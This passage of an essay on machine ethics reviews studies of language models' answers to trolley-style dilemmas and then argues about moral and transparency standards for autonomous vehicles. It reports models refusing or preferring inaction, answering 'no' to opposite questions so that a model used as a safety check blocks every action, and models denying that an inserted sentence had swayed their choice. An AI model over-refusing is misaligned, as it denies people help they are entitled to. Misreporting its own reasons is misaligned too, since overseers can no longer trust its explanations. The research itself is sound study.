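Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models on 460 short scenarios based on the Moral Machine. They used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages and presented the two groups in each scenario in both orders. Models often refuse to choose who should die, so the researchers started each answer with words to the effect that the car "should save" and let the model finish the sentence.

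For each of six attributes, such as age, they calculated how often a model spared one side. They then measured the distance between the model's six shares, $p_m$, and the human ones, $p_h$:

$$\text{misalignment} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6} (p_{h,i} - p_{m,i})^2}$$

The score runs from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o mini scored worst, mainly because it tended to choose the same side every time. For example, it spared humans over pets in 100% of cases.

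A model can get a high score even if it always agrees with most people. Suppose 75% of human choices favour one side on each of the six attributes, and a model always takes that side. It is off by 0.25 on each attribute, so it scores $\sqrt{6 \times 0.25^2} \approx 0.61$, which is worse than the three best models. Because the measure compares one model with a whole population, a model scores worse for being consistent where people disagree. It could improve its score by copying the spread of human answers, but a car that did this would choose at random, sparing the child three times out of four.

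Scores also varied with the language of the question. Across the five most widely spoken languages, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored from 0.38 in Chinese to 0.68 in Spanish. Mistranslations may explain some of the variation, but most models did no worse in languages with fewer speakers.

In a smaller test, Jin and colleagues paraphrased the question in five ways for two of the Llama models. At least four of the five answers agreed in 76% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected if the models had chosen between the two groups by coin toss. The verdicts were therefore much more consistent than chance, but in about a quarter of cases they depended noticeably on the wording.

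### Answering "no" to opposite questions

If you are in a meeting and your roommate needs help, you can either leave or stay. Someone who answers "no" when asked whether to leave should answer "yes" when asked whether to stay. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models often answer "no" to both kinds of question.

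Researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The first of the four studies compared them with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Respect for duties alone therefore can't explain their reluctance to act. The usual trolley cases can't show this, because doing nothing in them also follows the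 moral rule. In the conflicts over self-interest, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

Chatbot fine-tuning is a likely cause, at least for Llama. Meta's chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did one that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot fine-tuning may produce the biases because people usually rate answers one at a time, and "no, don't leave the meeting" and "no, don't stay in the meeting" can each sound sensible to someone who sees only one of them.

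### Naming the case and describing it

The wording of a prompt affects models' answers even in the most famous cases. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reported that ChatGPT's advice on the switch and the footbridge had become more utilitarian from one version to the next. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test on four OpenAI models. The original prompt only named the problem ("You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?"), while another prompt described the case. The table shows how often each model endorsed the sacrifice.

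| Model | Switch, named | Switch, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

In response to that prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear verdict 69% of the time, so its 14% may not reflect a deontological judgement. Himmelreich attributes these non-answers to the phrase "Should I", which asks for advice and may trigger safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the described version also asked "Should I" and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time.

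The footbridge results give some support to the idea of a utilitarian turn. Only o3-mini and o3 endorsed pushing when the prompt described the case, and both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o mini almost never advised pushing but called it morally permissible 92% of the time. Those answers are compatible, but they may be weak evidence of the model's moral judgments, because it kept answering "yes" to the switch case after Himmelreich reversed what "yes" meant.

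A model's answers can also change without any announced change to the model. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o endorsed the switch in 30% of its answers to the original prompt. Nine days later, the same version endorsed it in 14% of its answers to the same prompt, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters or other software around the model. Even thorough testing at one time therefore doesn't guarantee how a model will answer a week later.

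The switch case seems easy for newer models. All five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) called diverting the trolley permissible and labelled their reasoning utilitarian.

### Separating the stance from the answer

A model that answers "no" to opposite questions about a dilemma might have no settled stance, or the yes-or-no format might hide its stance. Huang (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million trials.

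A model may answer "no" because it favours the word itself, favours whichever option the prompt prints second, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated the first two biases by switching the question between "approve" and "oppose" and swapping the printed order of the answers. When "yes" was printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points more often if endorsing it meant answering "no" than if it meant answering "yes". The preference for the word "no" accounted for 70 of those points, and the preference for the second option accounted for the other 21. When "no" is printed first, the two biases work in opposite directions, so the gap shrinks to 70 − 21 = 49 points.

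Testing the third bias requires neutral labels, such as A for "yes" and B for "no". OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions, with a gap of 8 points that could be due to chance. But with neutral labels and its reasoning switched off, it showed a 42-point bias towards accepting whatever the question proposed, the largest such bias in the study. In ordinary questions, a bias towards the word "no" may cancel this out.

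Newer models were not generally less biased. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting but several clear ones with reasoning off.

Huang also measured each model's stance without a yes-or-no question, by asking it to rate how acceptable each of the two courses was:

$$\theta = \bar a_{\text{action}} - \bar a_{\text{alternative}}$$

The average ratings $\bar a$ run from 0 to 1, so $\theta$ runs from −1 to 1. In a typical model, $\theta$ varied by about 0.14 across equivalent wordings, much less than the largest yes-or-no biases. The ratings also mostly agreed with the decisions that models wrote in their own words (median correlation 0.87). A model can therefore have a fairly stable stance even when its yes-or-no answers contradict each other.

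### Fixed reasons and changing verdicts

Two groups of studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models are too rigid or too unstable.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether to break a promise. Another model sorted the reasons given in the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment (stage 1) to universal principles (stage 6). About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Every model scored above 0.90 on a standard measure of consistency across the dilemmas, where 1 is perfect.

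Kasat and colleagues call this "near-robotic" and suspect that fine-tuning teaches models to sound principled. The scale is too coarse to show that the answers were interchangeable, because two very different arguments can both fall in stage 5. A thoughtful person who applied the same principles to every dilemma would also look rigid on this measure.

Other studies found that models' verdicts change easily. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday conflicts from Reddit and asked who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as change when a model answers the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since a reader might trust a story less when its narrator is asking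 to be cleared of blame.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When prompts asked for both a verdict and an explanation but differed in the order or placement of the instructions, they produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. The researchers had chosen the sample so that nobody was at fault in a quarter of the stories. Verdicts on those stories were the least stable, so agreement might be higher in a sample with fewer of them. As with people choosing between kidney patients, most of the inconsistency came from close cases.

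In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant stories, such as an account of a foul smell, before moral questions. In cases with an obvious right answer, unpleasant stories made one small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. Most of that drop came from adding any story at all, because unpleasant stories lowered the figure by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones. The study used very small models to represent three of its four model families, so these numbers may not apply to leading models.

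These findings are compatible because Kasat and colleagues scored the kind of reason a model gave, while the other studies scored its verdict. A model's verdict can change while the kind of reason it gives stays the same. Suppose a researcher asks a model, in separate conversations, "Do you approve of throwing the switch?" and "Do you oppose throwing the switch?", and it answers "no" both times. It could defend both answers by saying that every life has equal worth, concluding in the first conversation that nobody may be sacrificed for others and in the second that five deaths are worse than one.

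The verdicts contradict each other, but both explanations appeal to the universal principle that lives have equal worth, and would probably be placed in the same stage. The principle is vague enough to support either verdict, since consequentialists and deontologists can both accept it and still disagree about what follows from it. A model that always cites this principle will sound consistent even when a change in wording changes its verdict.

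Models can also give reasons that leave out what changed their answer. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two groups to save from death, for example several young people or several old ones. Adding a sentence in favour of one group, such as a remark about the user's own preference, shifted the choices by 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point from repeating the question without such a sentence.

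Sometimes the sentence backfired and made the model favour the other group. The researchers followed up on a sample of these cases, from this task and a test of social stereotypes. In 78% of them, the model correctly identified the sentence but denied that it had affected the choice. People often can't identify what influenced their judgements either, so neither their explanations nor a model's are safe to take at face value. Switching on reasoning weakened the effect of the user's preference and strengthened the effect of examples of earlier choices.

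Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that studies like these have made researchers too pessimistic. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, as philosophers had done for an earlier benchmark. The lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, and those from four much smaller models covered almost as many. The leading models' ordinary answers scored only 68% to 72%. This is good evidence that models can recognise the relevant considerations, but it doesn't show that they weigh them the same way each time.

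### Blaming machine drivers

Models may reproduce people's double standards as well as their principles. In 2025, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 crash stories from earlier experiments in the United States and China, in which people had blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same harm. GPT-4 also blamed machine drivers more, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-4 rated identical actions as more harmful and more wrong when a machine was driving. Both models and people showed the difference again in a new crash story that was unlikely to be in the models' training data, so GPT-4 probably wasn't just repeating published results.

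This difference in blame may have a different cause in a model than in a person. Someone who finds it hard to imagine being a machine may have less sympathy for one, but a model could learn the same pattern from what people write about crashes. An insurer or court that used a language model to assess a robotaxi crash couldn't assume the model was neutral just because it was a machine.

### Options beyond the two on offer

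Trolley cases rule out a third option on purpose, but most real conflicts have one. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a reframing of the conflict to the options in each of 307 dilemmas. In the dilemma about the roommate and the meeting, a compromise might be to help for ten minutes and then return, while a reframing might bring in a friend who could help instead.

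Human participants chose one of the extra options 60% of the time when people had written them and 62% of the time when GPT-5 had. Fifteen models chose one an average of 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the models' gap. But human choices barely differed between the same two sets, so the models may favour options written in a model's style.

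Models can also write such options themselves. The evaluators generally preferred alternatives from three leading models to the ones people had written, although the models' suggestions had some weaknesses in practicality. The researchers had asked for alternatives, however, so the study doesn't show whether a model would look for one unprompted when given only two choices.

### From answers to actions

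Everything so far concerns what models write about a dilemma, but a model that acts, by sending emails or running other software, makes a series of choices and sees some of their results. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) tested whether this changes a model's behaviour in *TPvG*. They used a text version of an experiment in which a person can keep money or spend it to weaken someone else's electric shocks.

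Eleven models kept an average of £0.36 when they read a single description and said what they would do, but £7.28 when they had to decide round by round. GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to keeping £8.14. The average fell to £4.86 when the text also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock. Two models kept nothing in any version.

The wording may explain part of the increase, because the question changed along with the format, from "What would you choose to do?" to how much to spend in this round. The money and pain were also not real. But nine of the 11 models appeared more generous in their single answer than in the repeated task. This is a stronger warning than the mouse experiment gave about people, because the dilemma was the same both times.

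Different companies' models differ widely in tests of more ordinary conduct. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark of 100 everyday scenarios, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Anthropic's Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while xAI's Grok did almost anything users asked. Two models could both approve of throwing the switch and still differ this much, because the switch case doesn't test whether a model will refuse an instruction.

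A model's short answer does determine what happens when developers use the model as a safety check, as they sometimes do, with other software reading its "yes" or "no" and acting on it. Suppose one program goes ahead with an action only if the model answers "yes" to "Do you approve of this?", and another goes ahead unless the model answers "yes" to "Do you oppose this?" A model that always answers "no" to both questions will block every action in the first program and none in the second, even if its stance is stable.

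## Whether machines should be held to a different standard

Experiments can show that people judge machines differently from humans, but not whether they are right to. If people blame an automated vehicle more than a driver for the same crash, they may be prejudiced, or they may have noticed a difference that matters. Anyone who defends different standards has to explain what about machines, or the people who make them, justifies the difference.

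### Reflex and premeditation

Suppose an animal runs into the road, and a startled driver swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, thinks prosecutors would probably leave this driver alone, because a split-second reaction involves no forethought, malice or negligence. The programmer of an automated vehicle decides long beforehand what it will do. Lin, in *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, a radio interview, calls this "pre-scripting the accident". The argument has three steps:

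1. We excuse drivers for bad choices in an emergency because they have no time to make better ones.
2. Programmers do have time.
3. So programmers lack this excuse, and we can expect better decisions from them.

In one of Lin's examples, an automated car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. It detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind, which would give the passenger whiplash at worst. Its programmers designed it to avoid such collisions when it can, so it turns right, and the truck hits the children. Lin says this could count as premeditated homicide if the programmers foresaw it, and as gross negligence if they didn't.

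Those aren't the only two possibilities. A programmer might know that dodging will occasionally expose somebody else, and keep the rule because it prevents many more injuries and she can't yet make the car recognise the exceptions. Health officials who approve a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect make a similar decision, and nobody calls it premeditated homicide. Failing to foresee an odd combination of events is also negligent only if a careful person would have foreseen it. (Here she probably should have, since a car that has stopped at a crossing often has people in front of it.)

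The three steps look sound, but they support a standard based on how much time there was to decide, not on whether a machine is involved. A railway controller with ten minutes to decide where to send a runaway train can't claim to have acted on reflex either. Drivers also lose that excuse for anything they decided earlier. We blame a drunk driver for drinking and then driving, even if he could do nothing about his slow reactions at the moment of the crash.

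Someone can accept Lin's argument and still apply one standard to everybody, by judging people on the decisions they had time to make. This may partly explain why mentioning a robot's programmers made people less willing to approve of a sacrifice. The argument is weaker for a system that engineers trained on examples. We can blame the engineers if they had time to test it thoroughly and didn't, but they didn't choose its answer to that dilemma.

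### A program as a policy

A program determines what a car does in every crash of the same kind, whereas a driver's choice applies to only one. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, point out that programming a car to brake sharply for pedestrians gives it a disposition to brake, rather than causing a single act of braking. The car may never act on that disposition, or may do so many times.

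This affects which situations a decision-maker can ignore. Suppose each vehicle has a 0.01% chance of ever facing a certain kind of collision. An individual owner could reasonably never think about it. But if a company sells 100,000 of these vehicles, the chance that none of them faces it is

$$0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.0045\%$$

and on average ten of them will. The company therefore has to think about a case that almost every driver can leave alone.

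This is a good reason to demand more care from the company, but it doesn't settle which rule the company should adopt. Francis and Karhu argue against the obvious answer, which is that a machine should do whatever an impartial human ought to do in the same situation. They call this the Reduction to Acts Thesis, and they think it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human. If they are right, treating a program as a policy can make the standard for machines more permissive as well as stricter.

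### Not knowing who will die

Their main counterexample involves three unconscious patients. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has type B and Annabelle has type AB. All three have a disease that will soon take one of three equally likely forms, the same form in every patient. Each form is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug cures the two who would have died and kills the one who would have lived. A medical robot can give the drug to all three patients or to none.

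If a doctor controls the robot and knows that the disease has taken form A, giving the drug means killing Ali, who would have survived without it, to save the other two patients. Most people would be reluctant to do that. But if she has to decide without knowing the form, the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and giving it seems permissible.

Suppose a programmer has to set the robot's behaviour before the disease develops, and nobody can change it later. She knows as little as the second doctor about who is going to die, even though everyone will know by the time the robot acts. So it seems she may program the robot to do what the first doctor may not.

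One objection is that the programmer already knows she will disapprove of the drug later, because whichever form the disease takes, she will think it wrong to kill the healthy patient. It seems irrational for her to approve of the drug now if she is certain to disapprove of it once she learns which form the disease has taken.

Francis and Karhu answer by splitting the drug into three, one for each patient. Ali's drug affects only him and halves his risk of death. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 1/3 risk of death on an unconscious man who would otherwise have a 2/3 risk of dying from cancer, and giving Ali his drug seems no different. The same goes for Bianca and Annabelle. But giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original one.

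This is a strong argument against anyone who would refuse to kill Ali knowingly but would give him the separate drug. A utilitarian avoids the puzzle by approving of the drug in every version.

### Six people and one rule

The switch case has the same structure. Suppose an engineer programs an automatic switch before six workers draw lots for their places, five on the main track and one on the side track. Always diverting a runaway trolley cuts each worker's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6, as in the earlier argument for counting deaths. Before the draw, all six have a reason to prefer diversion, including the one it will kill. He can't say that the rule treated his life as less important than the others', because it improved his chances as much as theirs.

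The workers' individual risks add up to the expected number of deaths, which is 6 × 5/6 = 5 without diversion and 6 × 1/6 = 1 with it. When everyone is equally likely to be in each position, the rule with the fewest expected deaths is also the safest for each person.

Real positions are rarely equal. Let $p_i$ be the chance that worker $i$ is the one on the side track. Her risk of death is

$$1 - p_i \ \text{ if the switch never diverts}, \qquad p_i \ \text{ if it always does}$$

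so diversion makes her safer whenever $p_i$ is below one half. The argument can cope with a fair amount of inequality. A worker who is on the side track 40% of the time still gains, because his risk falls from 60% to 40%.

Suppose a trolley is heading for five of six workers, and a machine always diverts it to the side track, where the sixth is working. If one worker is on the side track 75% of the time and the others are there 5% of the time each, diversion raises his risk of death from 25% to 75% and lowers theirs from 95% to 5%. The rule reduces the expected number of deaths from five to one, but it is not in this worker's interest.

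### Passengers and pedestrians

Roads are more like this last case, since some people spend much more time in cars than others. Imagine a town of 100,000 people whose vehicles face 100 dilemmas over the residents' lifetimes. In each, the vehicle must kill either its only passenger or five pedestrians. The table uses these invented numbers to show the lifetime risk of dying in such a dilemma for three kinds of resident.

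| Resident | Vehicles protect passengers | Vehicles minimise deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Walks an average amount, never rides | 50 in 10,000 | 0 in 10,000 |
| Rides four times the average, walks a tenth | 5 in 10,000 | 40 in 10,000 |

Minimising deaths saves 400 lives in the town as a whole, but it makes the frequent rider eight times as likely to die in one of these crashes. In the earlier social dilemma, all eleven car owners preferred a general rule of minimising deaths because each was equally likely to be the passenger. The frequent rider is more likely than others to be the passenger, so she has a selfish reason to oppose the rule even if it binds everyone.

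An argument from fairness might also justify the rule to her, even if the rule doesn't benefit her. Lin suggests that people in automated vehicles arguably should bear more of the risk, or all of it, because they bring the machine onto public roads. This argument is less convincing if she rides because a disability prevents her from walking.

A passenger might consent to a rule that sacrifices her to save others. In one of Lin's examples, your car meets a school bus on a narrow cliff road. If it hits the bus, each of the 30 people involved has a one in three chance of dying, so about ten will die. If it drives off the cliff, only you will. Lin thinks you might be willing to choose the cliff yourself, but that a car shouldn't choose it for you when you didn't know it could. Telling passengers the rule beforehand would answer much of that complaint, at least for people who have another way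 to travel. It wouldn't help to justify a rule that sacrifices pedestrians to save passengers, since pedestrians don't agree to a manufacturer's terms before crossing the road.

Whether a rule is in someone's interests can also depend on when in their life we ask. At birth, a rule that favours the young could improve everyone's chances of a long life, because it would protect them before it counted against them. For a woman who is already 75, the same rule only makes the roads more dangerous. A rule that favours women over men would disadvantage men throughout their lives, so they could object to it at any age.

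### Limits of the argument from equal risk

The transplant case shows that equal risk can't be enough. Suppose six people are equally likely to be the healthy one, and the other five will need organs. A robot surgeon programmed to kill the healthy one and share out the organs would cut everyone's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6, as the switch does, but most people would still find it abhorrent.

Francis and Karhu mention a similar proposal, and another in which a town fits its ambulances with brakes that won't stop for a pedestrian if stopping would kill more people on board than it would save. They claim only that being in everyone's interest beforehand counts in a rule's favour, not that it is enough to make the rule permissible. So a programmer still needs something like the principles philosophers have proposed for ordinary trolley cases. A swerve that kills one person to spare five doesn't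 use that person's body, which makes it more like the switch case than the transplant case, but the disputes about why that matters apply to programs too.

The philosopher Johann Frick would reject their conclusion about the robot as well. Under his Decomposition Test, a procedure is permissible only if each action it requires is justifiable to everyone at the time, whether a person or a programmed machine performs it. Frick imagines a machine that picks ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them, and uses the results to cure the other 90. Even if every child would accept a 10% risk of death for a 90% chance of a cure, starting the machine seems wrong. Frick argues that this is because nobody could justify the experiments to the ten once the machine had picked them.

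Francis and Karhu change the order of events. In their version, pressing a button immediately kills ten children at random, and doctors then study their bodies. None of the children minded their bodies being studied. No one ever chooses to harm a child whose name is already known, but pressing the button seems just as wrong. They conclude that the wrong is killing children to use their bodies, not failing Frick's test.

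They also say that the test makes no sense for machines, because a machine isn't a moral agent, so the decisions to program and deploy it can be justified or unjustified but its behaviour can't. This is true, but it doesn't answer Frick's worry. A pedestrian in the path of a swerving car can still ask its programmers to justify their rule to him now, and that question doesn't treat the car as an agent. The programmers would have to cite the odds he faced before the emergency, and the two sides disagree about whether that is good enough.

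A related difficulty arises if somebody can override the machine. It would be strange to program the robot to give the drug, and then stop it on learning that Ali would die. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to cases where nobody can intervene, which would include most emergencies on the road. Alternatively, the earlier decision might change what is right later, as a lottery does. Suppose ten people could each have ten units of some benefit, or eight could have twelve and two could have five. If they hold a fair lottery for the unequal shares, each expects 10.6 units, and there is a good case for honouring the result even though it is unequal.

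### How other people respond to a rule

Programming can also affect people who never meet the machine. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to any hostage-taking with lethal force, killing the hostages too. If every would-be kidnapper knew this, there might be no kidnappings, so it could be permissible to program the robots this way. It would still be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping, when it is too late to deter anyone.

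A rule can also be worse than the individual act. Lin describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The one with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a driver who steered towards him might be making the least bad choice. But a rule of always doing so would penalise people for wearing helmets, and Lin worries that some riders would stop wearing them.

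A rule that cars should hit the rider with the helmet could backfire if riders responded by giving up their helmets. Suppose there are a million riders, cars face this choice ten times a year, and the rule saves three lives a year. If 10,000 riders gave up their helmets, and this raised each one's annual risk of death by 1 in 2,000, five more people would die each year, which is more than the rule saves. However, a rider's chance of being in one of those ten crashes is only about 1 in 100,000, so giving up the helmet would add about fifty times as much risk as it could remove. The rule would therefore backfire only if riders badly misjudged the risk, though it would be unfair to careful riders either way.

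A manoeuvre is more likely to change how other people behave if many cars make it. Lin notes that if everyone knows an automated car will slow down or swerve to avoid a crash, other drivers may cut in front of it on purpose. One unusually cautious human driver wouldn't have this effect, because nobody could tell which car was hers.

### Delegating harm

Some reasons that permit or excuse a human's choice don't apply to a machine. Most people think that a driver may refuse to die for five strangers. An automated vehicle has no life to protect, so its maker can't claim that permission for it. The owner might say that the car acts for her, as a bodyguard would. A government that sets the rules for every car couldn't make that argument, because it is supposed to give her life and a pedestrian's equal weight.

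We forgive a driver who swerves into a bus queue in terror, but we don't think he did the right thing. If engineers programmed a fleet of cars to do the same, they would be choosing it calmly, and his terror wouldn't excuse them.

A different objection is that nobody may be responsible for what the machine does. The machine can't be, because it doesn't understand that harming people is wrong. Its makers may not be fully responsible either, if they took reasonable care and couldn't have predicted its behaviour. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine make decisions that could kill someone unless a person can answer for the result.

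One reply is that compensation doesn't require blame. An insurer can pay a victim's family even if nobody did anything wrong. Punishment does require blame, but it is hard to believe that being able to punish someone matters more than preventing deaths. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people and courts could punish somebody for 60 of those deaths, while machines would kill 40 people with nobody to punish. Choosing the human drivers would mean accepting 60 more deaths so that courts could punish someone for some of the deaths. Accountability would be a much better reason to prefer humans if the two were equally safe.

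The objection is stronger outside traffic. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a person who understands what is at stake should make and communicate decisions such as sentencing someone to life in prison or denying someone life-saving treatment. She thinks something would be missing even if an AI system always agreed with the experts. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can violate that duty.

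Susienka treats vehicles as a separate case, because driving decisions are urgent and the people involved usually have no prior relationship like that of a doctor and patient. This seems right. A panicking driver doesn't give a pedestrian much consideration, so she loses less of it when a machine is driving.

### Opaque machines and opaque people

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life should not be used unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks, which learn from data how to turn inputs into decisions and are hard even for their makers to interpret. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) calls this requirement a double standard.

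Humans can't explain their own decisions very well. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence, but not the process in her brain that gave each one its weight, and she may have found her official reasons after reaching the decision. This fits the finding that most people can't name the difference between a means and a side effect even when it has influenced their verdicts. We may not mind this because we wrongly think we understand how other people make decisions, an explanation that Young (2022) reports from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues.

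Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask machines for the kind of reasons we accept from people. For example, an insurer's algorithm could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They want the standard to depend on how much is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. Some may object that one algorithm can affect millions of people, but they reply that a supreme court can too. They also address the objection that nobody can punish an algorithm, arguing that we threaten people with punishment to counter temptations that an algorithm doesn't have. This argument overlooks the company that sells the algorithm, which may be tempted to release it before it is ready.

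*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* (Hill, 2024) replies that even machines as transparent as humans may still need to be more transparent. The hidden processes in human brains are similar from person to person, change slowly and are fairly safe, while those in AI systems vary widely and change fast. Hill's extreme example is an AI system that interprets its instructions so strangely that it turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would do. A more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill adds that if new kinds of humans appeared whose minds were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either, so the same test applies to both and there is no double standard.

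On the road, human drivers do well on stability and uniformity but less well on safety, since they kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. But they kill in familiar ways, and we have had decades to respond with breath tests and rumble strips. Few people were prepared for a robotaxi to pull over with a woman trapped underneath it. Hill's argument therefore justifies extra scrutiny of a new system. The case for that scrutiny should weaken as the system builds a record, and strengthen again when a software update changes how it drives.

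A long test record could satisfy much of Hill's concern without any explanation, but engineers still need explanations when something goes wrong. In 2018, a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after an automatic system pushed the nose down because it registered the nose as too high. To fix the system, engineers also had to know that it had relied on a single faulty sensor. They can't redesign a driver's brain in the same way, so it is reasonable to demand a deeper explanation from the maker of a machine than from a driver.

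### The cost of a stricter standard

Delaying a safer system leads to more deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 4,000 deaths a year on the trips that automated vehicles could take over, and the vehicles would cause 20% fewer. If regulators keep them off the road for five years, until they are five times as safe as humans, the delay will result in 800 more deaths a year, or 4,000 in total.

This calculation assumes that regulators know how safe the vehicles are. Suppose instead that the vehicles are equally likely to be 50% safer than humans or 10% more dangerous. They are still 20% safer on average, so uncertainty alone doesn't make waiting better. But if a small trial could show within a year which is true, starting with a small fleet would be better than releasing the vehicles everywhere at once. Regulators treat new drugs in much the same way, so this kind of caution doesn't require a special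 standard for machines.

Another complaint is that automated vehicles will kill some people whom human drivers would have missed, even if they kill fewer in total. Those people's families might find little comfort in the lower total. But replacing drunk drivers with careful ones would also kill some people who would otherwise have lived, since different cars would be in different places, and nobody thinks that is a reason to keep drunk drivers on the road.

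Zerilli and colleagues allow that a higher standard would probably be justified for AI that could be much more accurate and less biased than people. Automated vehicles may already meet that condition on safety, given their record on city streets. However, requiring a manufacturer to make its cars as safe as it reasonably can is different from banning them until they reach a distant target, because only the ban leaves people with more dangerous drivers in the meantime.

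### Whether consistency is a virtue

Requiring more consistency from machines than from people needs its own defence, because a rule can be applied consistently and still be wrong. Suppose vehicles face 100 dilemmas in which they must hit either five people or one. If they always hit the five, they kill 500 people. If they choose at random, they kill about 300. Someone who judges these cases by the number of deaths would prefer the random vehicles, and would consider making them consistent an improvement only if they always hit the one.

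Consistency also makes cars predictable, so people can plan around them. When engineers find a mistake in a consistent system, they can correct it in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Until they find it, though, every car will make the same mistake, as happened in San Francisco when the traffic lights went out.

Consistency can also be a matter of fairness. If a car brakes for one child but not for another in the same circumstances, the second child's parents have good reason to object that the treatment was arbitrary. But a fixed rule doesn't always prevent arbitrary treatment. A rule of always staying in lane ignores whether the pavement is empty or crowded, even though that affects whether the car should swerve. A driver who sometimes leaves the lane may look inconsistent only because she takes such differences into account.

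One reason we tolerate variation in human choices is that we sometimes think both choices are acceptable. If a bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to, it isn't a mistake for one bystander to turn it and another to leave it alone. The same reasoning would let two manufacturers adopt different rules, and it gives no reason to be stricter with them than with the bystanders.

We sometimes tolerate inconsistent choices because we think either choice is acceptable, and sometimes only because we are making allowances for human limits. A driver who freezes on Monday and swerves on Tuesday has limited time, attention and self-control, and we forgive him without approving of both choices. One way to tell the two kinds of tolerance apart is to imagine removing the limits. If a railway controller with ten minutes to think sends one train towards five people and the next towards one, and can't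 name any difference between the cases, most of us would expect a better explanation from him than from the driver. This suggests that much of our tolerance for drivers is an allowance for what they can't help, and a manufacturer can't claim that allowance for a choice it had months to think about.

Engineers can't foresee every situation either, and they may not know how to make a trained system treat similar cases alike. They deserve some allowance for a failure that careful testing wouldn't have revealed. But once they receive reports of the failure, they can't use the same excuse if they leave the cars unchanged and it happens again.

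## What laws require and what algorithms do

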